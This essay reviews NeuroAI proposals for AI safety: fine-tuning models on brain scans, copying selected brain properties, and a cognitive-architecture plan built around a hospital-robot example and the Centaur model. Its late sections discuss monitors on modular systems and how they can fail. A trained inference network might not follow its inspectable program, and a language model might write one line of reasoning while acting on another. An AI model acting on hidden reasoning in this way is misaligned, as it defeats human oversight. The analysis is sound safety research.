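Most AI training data record what people write, choose or do, which shows the result of their thinking but little of the process. Brain recordings might show more of the process, which could help with judgements people struggle to explain, or with cases such as deceit, where someone's thoughts and behaviour differ.

Speech models give the most encouraging results. Mineault and colleagues describe work in which Moussa and colleagues fine-tuned three families of speech models on brain scans of people listening to stories. The models got better at recognizing speech and identifying sentence types, and relied less on low-level features of the sound. *BrainWavLM* (2025) reports a similar shift from sound toward meaning. Its model also got better at predicting activity in people and brain regions outside the fine-tuning data. Later that year, *Brain-tuning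 Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) extended the method by mapping several people's responses onto a common space, so one model could learn from all of them.

These gains are in understanding speech, and an experiment closer to safety found no benefit. Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, used brain scans of people judging how moral or immoral actions were. They fine-tuned language models on the scans, on a benchmark of moral judgements called ETHICS, or on both. They measured how well each model's internal activity predicted brain activity unseen in training. For the largest model, the correlation was 0.271 before fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both. For another, it fell from 0.217 to 0.213. Adding the scans did not reliably improve accuracy on ETHICS either. The models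 also predicted activity in the relevant brain regions no better than in visual areas, which served as a control.

The result is weak evidence against the idea, because the largest model had only 864 million parameters and there were few scans. Success would also have been limited evidence in favour, because a model that can predict how people judge a theft might still help someone commit one.

Brain data must also compete with behaviour, which is much cheaper to collect. Mineault and colleagues compare the two by the amount of information each carries:

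| Source | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Speech | 39 |
| Overt behaviour, general estimate | 10 |
| Implanted electrodes, decoding speech | 13.33 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 6.95 |
| EEG, free spelling | 1.31 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movement | 0.087 |

"NeuroAI for AI Safety" takes 10 bits per second as its benchmark and concludes that implanted electrodes can reach it and fMRI comes within a factor of two. Even the fastest human recording in the paper's survey, an EEG method at 16.86 bits per second, has less than half the information rate of speech. That method relies on the brain's response to flickering images, so it has less to offer for training AI.

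The comparison also ignores what the bits are about. A decoding rate measures how quickly a device can recover what someone is trying to say or do, but the case for brain data depends on it revealing what people can't or won't express. A few bits about a hidden intention might be more useful than many about the next word. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" accepts that before anyone collects brain data on a large scale, researchers need to find a task where it adds something that behaviour can't provide at a similar cost.

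### Can engineers copy only the good parts?

Mineault and colleagues propose copying only chosen properties of the brain, such as robust perception, cooperation and the ability to understand other minds. They agree that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce its flaws, including people's tendency to wage war, favour their own group and fall for manipulation. They also say that starting from an exemplary person such as Gandhi would raise problems of its own, and even identical twins can lead very different lives.

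This is most plausible for perception, since researchers can study how the visual cortex recognizes a dog without copying anyone's prejudices or temper. Cooperation is harder to isolate. Understanding what others believe and want helps people cooperate, but it also helps them deceive, and loyalty within a group can go with hostility to outsiders. An engineer who copies the ability still has to give the AI a good motive, which is much of what makes AI safety difficult.

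Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose work the roadmap discusses, wants to directly identify the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them and install them in AI. He estimates that 96% of the brain learns from scratch during life, while a much smaller "steering" system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, provides innate drives. If those drives are fairly simple and separate circuits, selective copying could work for motives too. But according to *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, a summary of his revised series, brain-like AI poses a distinct and unsolved alignment problem, and the design of the reward function is central to it.

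Developers can select some of what a network learns from brain data, but only coarsely. Fine-tuning *BrainWavLM* on data from the whole cortex worsened its predictions for areas that process basic sound, because areas that process meaning outnumbered them. Training on the auditory cortex alone fixed this. Separating a person's fair judgements from their biased ones would require much finer selection.

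The reply is weakest for whole-brain simulations. They appeal because they might copy every property that makes people safe, including those nobody understands, but they would also copy aggression and the desire for power. "NeuroAI for AI Safety" suggests that interpretability tools might one day help steer such a model, but calls this speculative.

Even an AI that faithfully copied human decency might not be safe. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that people should expect no better alignment from general AI than from well-behaved humans and trained animals. Society can tolerate that standard in individuals with ordinary powers, but it is less reassuring for a system that runs much faster than a person. Mineault and colleagues themselves doubt that people could reason reliably about such a system.

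### Safer, or just more capable?

Neuroscience has long helped make AI more capable. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) notes that convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, drew on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's studies of the visual cortex. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroAI has mostly pursued capability, and they prefer approaches that improve safety without greatly increasing capability. The two are hard to separate, because robust vision would make both cars and weapons more reliable, and the clearest benefit of brain data so far, better speech processing, is a gain in capability.

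More recent proposals have the same difficulty. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) draws on a US National Science Foundation workshop to set out a research programme around three gaps in current AI: it struggles to interact with the physical world, its learning is brittle, and it uses a lot of energy and data. Better learning could make AI safer, but closing all three gaps would mainly make it more useful and cheaper to run. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* proposes actions, compositional structure and episodic memory as a route to safe and interpretable AI, but a system that can act and remember its past is also a more capable agent. Mineault is more optimistic, arguing in a talk described in Devcon's *NeuroAI for AI safety* that NeuroAI can support technologies that favour defence over attack.

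If current rates continue, the proposals that need the most data would probably also arrive too late for the first very powerful AI systems. By the roadmap's figures, the computing power behind AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, while the number of neurons that researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. Mineault (2026), in *Building AI Neuroscience*, suggests using AI agents to read the literature, generate hypotheses and write analysis code. This could shorten much of the work, but researchers would still have to make the recordings.

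## What did Tavares and his co-authors propose, and would it make AI safer?

Tavares wrote the roadmap's chapter on cognitive architectures with Eli Bingham, Emily Mackevicius and Karen Schroeder of Basis, Julian Jara-Ettinger of Yale and Marcelo Mattar of New York University. Cognitive architectures are formal theories of the mind, which researchers have mostly built by hand, over many years, to explain a few psychological effects in narrow tasks. The six authors want a much broader architecture, built mostly through machine learning.

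They start from the premise that nobody can yet define "safe" precisely enough for a computer to check. To make up for this, they propose using human inductive biases, the assumptions that lead a learner to prefer some explanations over others when data are scarce. For example, a person who sees a ball roll behind a sofa assumes that it still exists. The chapter in Mineault and colleagues' roadmap argues that biases like this would help an AI interpret limited evidence sensibly, explore carefully and fall back on reasonable defaults.

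### Data instead of hand-written rules

Attempts to write these biases down have worked only in small demonstrations. The first part of the proposal therefore replaces the written definition with a collection of tasks and records of how people perform them. A network that learns to match the records should pick up the biases behind them, even if nobody can state those biases.

The authors look for tasks that require general abilities, that people and machines can do through the same interface, and that people do much better than AI. ARC puzzles fitted these criteria well in 2024. They also suggest physics puzzles, video games, animal behaviour, and records of people playing chess or writing software.

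They consider existing data insufficient because many psychology experiments repeat the same situation, while people are most impressive when they get one chance in a changing world. They want experiments that follow the same people through many tasks and deliberately change the conditions. These would record choices, eye movements, pupil size and sometimes brain activity.

### A language for minds and tasks

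The second part is a probabilistic programming language that goes beyond existing ones such as Pyro. A programmer could use a large neural network as one of a program's random choices. For example, one line might use a language model to list the likely reasons a hospital room is dark, with a probability for each, and the program would then apply ordinary Bayesian reasoning to them.

The language would also describe tasks as programs that specify what an agent can sense, what it can do and how its actions change the world. Researchers could then reuse their tools across tasks. They could also run these programs backward to infer a person's goal from their behaviour.

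The theory behind the language is resource rationality, the view that minds make the best use of limited time and computation. Probability theory and an agent's goals determine the ideal decision, but working it out uses up both, so a sensible mind stops when more thought is unlikely to be worth the effort. Tavares discussed the idea in *How Machines Learn to Ignore the Noise* (2025), a Machine Learning Street Talk interview with him and the computer scientist Kevin Ellis. According to a summary by VoiceRank, he applied it to abstraction, saying that how much detail to keep depends on the computation available and the tasks you expect to face.

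### A robot at a dark doorway

The third part consists of three linked foundation models, one each for behaviour, cognition and inference. A hypothetical example shows how they would work together. A hospital robot delivering linen comes to a room that is not on its map, with the door ajar and the lights off. The robot can go in, or knock and wait.

The behaviour model predicts what people would do but doesn't explain why. For example, it might predict that most people would walk into a silent room but would knock if they heard a rustle.

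The cognitive model takes those predictions and a description of the task, and writes a probabilistic program that would produce the same behaviour. The program might contain these assumptions:

- 20% of dark rooms are occupied.
- A visitor hears a rustle at 60% of occupied rooms and 10% of empty ones.
- Walking in on a patient costs 10 points, and knocking costs 3 in lost time.

Silence is itself evidence that a room is empty. It lowers the probability that someone is inside from 20% to (0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.80 = 0.1. Going in then has an expected cost of 0.1 × 10 = 1. That is below 3, so the robot goes in. After a rustle, the probability that someone is inside rises to

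(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6

The expected cost of going in is now 6, so the robot knocks.

The inference model is a network that takes the program, the evidence and a computing budget, and directly produces an approximate answer with little computation. This small program can be solved exactly, but a realistic one would have far too many possibilities for that. The model would learn from published models with known solutions, from slow but accurate algorithms, and from human data such as how long chess players spend on each move.

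Resource rationality determines how accurate the answer has to be. The robot should knock whenever the probability of a patient is above 30%, because 0.3 × 10 = 3. If a rough estimate puts the probability between 50% and 70%, more computing can't change the decision. If the estimate is between 25% and 35%, more computing may be worthwhile.

### Where would the caution come from?

The authors expect an AI with human-like inductive biases to show "appropriate caution in novel situations". But the robot's caution depends heavily on the 10 points it loses for walking in on a patient. If it lost 100 points instead, it would knock whenever the probability was above 3%, so it would knock at silent rooms too, even though its beliefs about rooms and rustling would be the same. A machine could therefore understand the world just as people do and still walk in without knocking, because its goals give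 too little weight to the patient.

Most of the chapter's examples concern beliefs, such as the belief that hidden objects still exist. It also mentions social biases, which could help a machine learn what patients mind, but the machine would still need a reason to act on that knowledge. Even in people, these biases don't guarantee caution, since toddlers have many of them and still have to be kept away from stairs.

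The proposal has an advantage here over simply imitating people, because a program can keep beliefs and costs separate. Engineers could copy human beliefs and set the costs themselves. But much of the safety would then come from choosing the right costs, which is the specification problem that the biases were supposed to help solve.

### Can human behaviour teach the rest?

Separating beliefs from costs is difficult because behaviour reflects both. One person who knocks might think there is a 60% chance of a patient inside and put the cost of intruding at 10. Another might think the chance is 6% and put the cost at 100. The expected cost is 6 either way, so one observation fits both programs. Suppose both people then learn that only 5% of such rooms are occupied. The first would walk in, because the expected cost is now 0.5, but the second would still knock, because it is 5. This is a good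 reason to run the experiments the authors want, which change the conditions and measure people's beliefs directly.

The best evidence on how much a model can learn from behaviour comes from Centaur, a language model that Mattar also helped create. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) transcribed 160 psychology experiments into plain text, with more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices. *Nature* published the work as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

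The table converts the 2024 paper's log scores into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model gave to the choice a person actually made:

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialist psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Two-option task with a third option added | 66% | 54% | 38% |
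| Logical reasoning, absent from the training data | 19% | 15% | – |

Centaur performed well with a new story and a changed task, which is encouraging for a method that relies on generalization. It did much worse on logical reasoning questions based on the US law school admission test. That test normally offers five answers per question, and if the experiment did too, guessing would have done about as well as Centaur.

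Critics dispute whether these results amount to a model of the mind. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicts people's choices well but generates behaviour that differs systematically from theirs. One of the tests was a reversal learning task, where participants have to adapt after the better option changes. Prediction is easier because the model sees the person's actual earlier choices, whereas in a simulation it has to build on its own. Binz and colleagues had found human-like behaviour in similar simulations of three experiments, so the result depends on the task. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues also found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Live Science covered further research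 suggesting that the model had memorized patterns.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes the more basic objection that Centaur specifies no mechanism of thought. The same method could probably fit any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not a human produced them.

Tavares and his co-authors largely agree, since they write that a behaviour model does not explain cognition. They want to use it to generate data for the cognitive model, which an opaque simulator can do if its behaviour is realistic. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tested a similar idea. AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro developed theories from 50 experiments in which Centaur replaced the participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten held-out human experiments and concluded that such theories can generalize to people.

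That supports linking the first two models, although the experiments involved only choices between pairs of options. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026), which describes a similar cycle, adds that researchers must keep checking the simulator against new human data, because otherwise its mistakes would end up in the programs.

None of this evidence concerns dangerous situations. People in psychology experiments usually have little to lose, so their choices may reveal little about how they behave when someone could get hurt. Mineault and colleagues warn elsewhere in the roadmap that a system can imitate human behaviour through shortcuts and then fail catastrophically in new conditions.

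### Checking one part at a time

According to the chapter, people could inspect and verify each part of a cognitive architecture separately, and the connections between parts would be natural places for monitors and safety limits. But the proposed language is designed to allow large neural networks as parts, and nobody can read those line by line.

Engineers could still check such a part from outside. They could measure how often the robot's vision network misses a patient, record everything it passes to the planner, and replace it if a better one became available. But these checks would give little assurance about how the network performs in a kind of room where nobody has tested it, and the robot is in such a room.

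One remedy is to give each part a guarantee that holds under stated conditions. The vision network might be guaranteed to miss at most one patient in 100 when the lights are on. In a dark room the guarantee would no longer hold, and a monitor could make the robot stop. Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. David Dalrymple, who has worked on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, discusses it in The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, along with small neural networks that people can verify. He also discusses how hard it is to scale up such proofs, which matters here because foundation models are very large.

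Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose the vision network misses one patient in 100, and the planner enters only rooms that the network classifies as empty. A third part, meant to ensure the linen arrives, makes the robot look again whenever the network classifies a room as occupied. If the errors are independent, a robot that looks up to 100 times at an occupied room has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of walking in on the patient.

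Modularity would still help here, because an engineer could find the rule about looking again and limit it. A single large network might have no such rule to find. But somebody would first have to test the whole system, because the separate checks would not have revealed the problem.

### Does the program control the robot?

A readable program provides assurance only if it determines what the robot does. In the proposed design, the inference model works out what the program implies and the robot acts on the answer. But the inference model is a trained network, so it could learn that people usually knock at dark doors and give that answer whatever the program contained. An inspector would then be reading a program that seemed plausible but did not cause the robot's behaviour.

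Written reasoning in language models has the same weakness, because a model can write down one line of thought and act on another.

A program is easier to test than a paragraph of English because it has an exact meaning. Tavares and his co-authors want inference methods whose answers approach the exact ones as computing power grows, so that a slow, careful calculation could reveal when a fast model wasn't following its program. Researchers could also change the program and check whether the robot's behavior changes with it. If they set the penalty for disturbing a patient to zero and the robot still knocks, something other than the program is controlling it.

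These tests work best on small programs, where an exact answer is feasible. They can't show that a variable called "occupied" tracks patients rather than, say, warm objects. A line of code that calls a language model to judge whether it is safe to go in would be readable but explain almost nothing. The more of the reasoning happens in such calls, the less an inspector learns from the rest of the program.

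### Cost, time and scale

The authors say their system is within reach of current technology, but they give no budget or date, and they list three obstacles. Collecting enough behavioural data, and especially neural data, is slow and expensive. Training the new models would take a lot of computing power. Building the language would be about as hard as building a deep learning framework such as PyTorch.

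They take some comfort in these risks being mostly independent. But if the design needs all three efforts to succeed and each has a 70% chance, the chance that all of them do is only 34%. The pieces are useful separately, which helps. Even the critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* calls Centaur's collection of experiments a valuable resource. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* also suggests that one piece now takes less work to build, since its agents used an existing general-purpose model to write theories.

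A common objection to the whole plan is that scale beats built-in structure. The computer scientist Rich Sutton made the best-known case for this in his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), arguing that general methods which exploit more computing power eventually overtake systems built around human knowledge. In Hazy Research's *An Unserious Person's Take on Axiomatic Knowledge* (2024), a Stanford researcher who had tried to combine logical rules with statistics recalls finding the idea very appealing but admits that a love of logic and maths "didn't obviously lead to systems that worked."

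The proposal partly follows this lesson, because it would use large networks to learn its biases from large datasets. Its main aim is also safety rather than performance. A hospital might accept a slower robot if engineers could check why it enters a room. However, the design would do little to make AI safer unless developers also accepted the loss of performance and used it.

Progress in AI also undermines the way the authors choose tasks. They treat a large performance gap between people and machines as a sign that human biases are worth copying, but models have since closed that gap on ARC. The authors also note that Agent57, a system that plays Atari games, mastered them with strategies quite unlike people's. This suggests that researchers could instead choose tasks by comparing how people and machines act when their scores are equal, including which risks they take. That might suit safety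 better, since closing a gap in scores mostly makes AI more capable.

Resource rationality raises another problem for copying people. According to the theory, human shortcuts suit the limits of a human brain, so a machine with a thousand times the computing power should use different ones. Researchers could compare the inference model with people when both have similar computing power, but they would have no human data for a model with much more. They could check that model against exact calculations, but only on small problems.

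### What Tavares has said about AI risk

Tavares has said little publicly about AI risk in his own name. His clearest statement about preventing harm is his 2022 one on causally fair systems for decisions such as hiring. The roadmap also expresses concern that people could lose control of advanced agents with harmful goals, but he is one of its fifteen authors.

Basis' 2022 founding document, which Fan Yang (2025) republished with a Chinese translation, is also a joint statement. It describes a "universal reasoning engine" that would let a group of any size safely apply the world's knowledge to any decision. In it, Basis commits to considering the effects of its work on individuals and society but doesn't explain what would make such an engine safe. Basis also plans to release its core software under permissive open-source licences, which would make it hard to keep the software from people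 who wanted to misuse it.

In a January 2026 talk about Basis, Kiran Gopinathan, a research scientist there, described current machine learning techniques as often "ad-hoc, opaque and hard to analyse". These problems are a reason to want systems that people can understand, however likely a catastrophe is. Three months later, Tavares joined a panel whose topics included the governance of reasoning systems, but the event page, Mintz's *From Agents to World Models* (2026), does not include his views.
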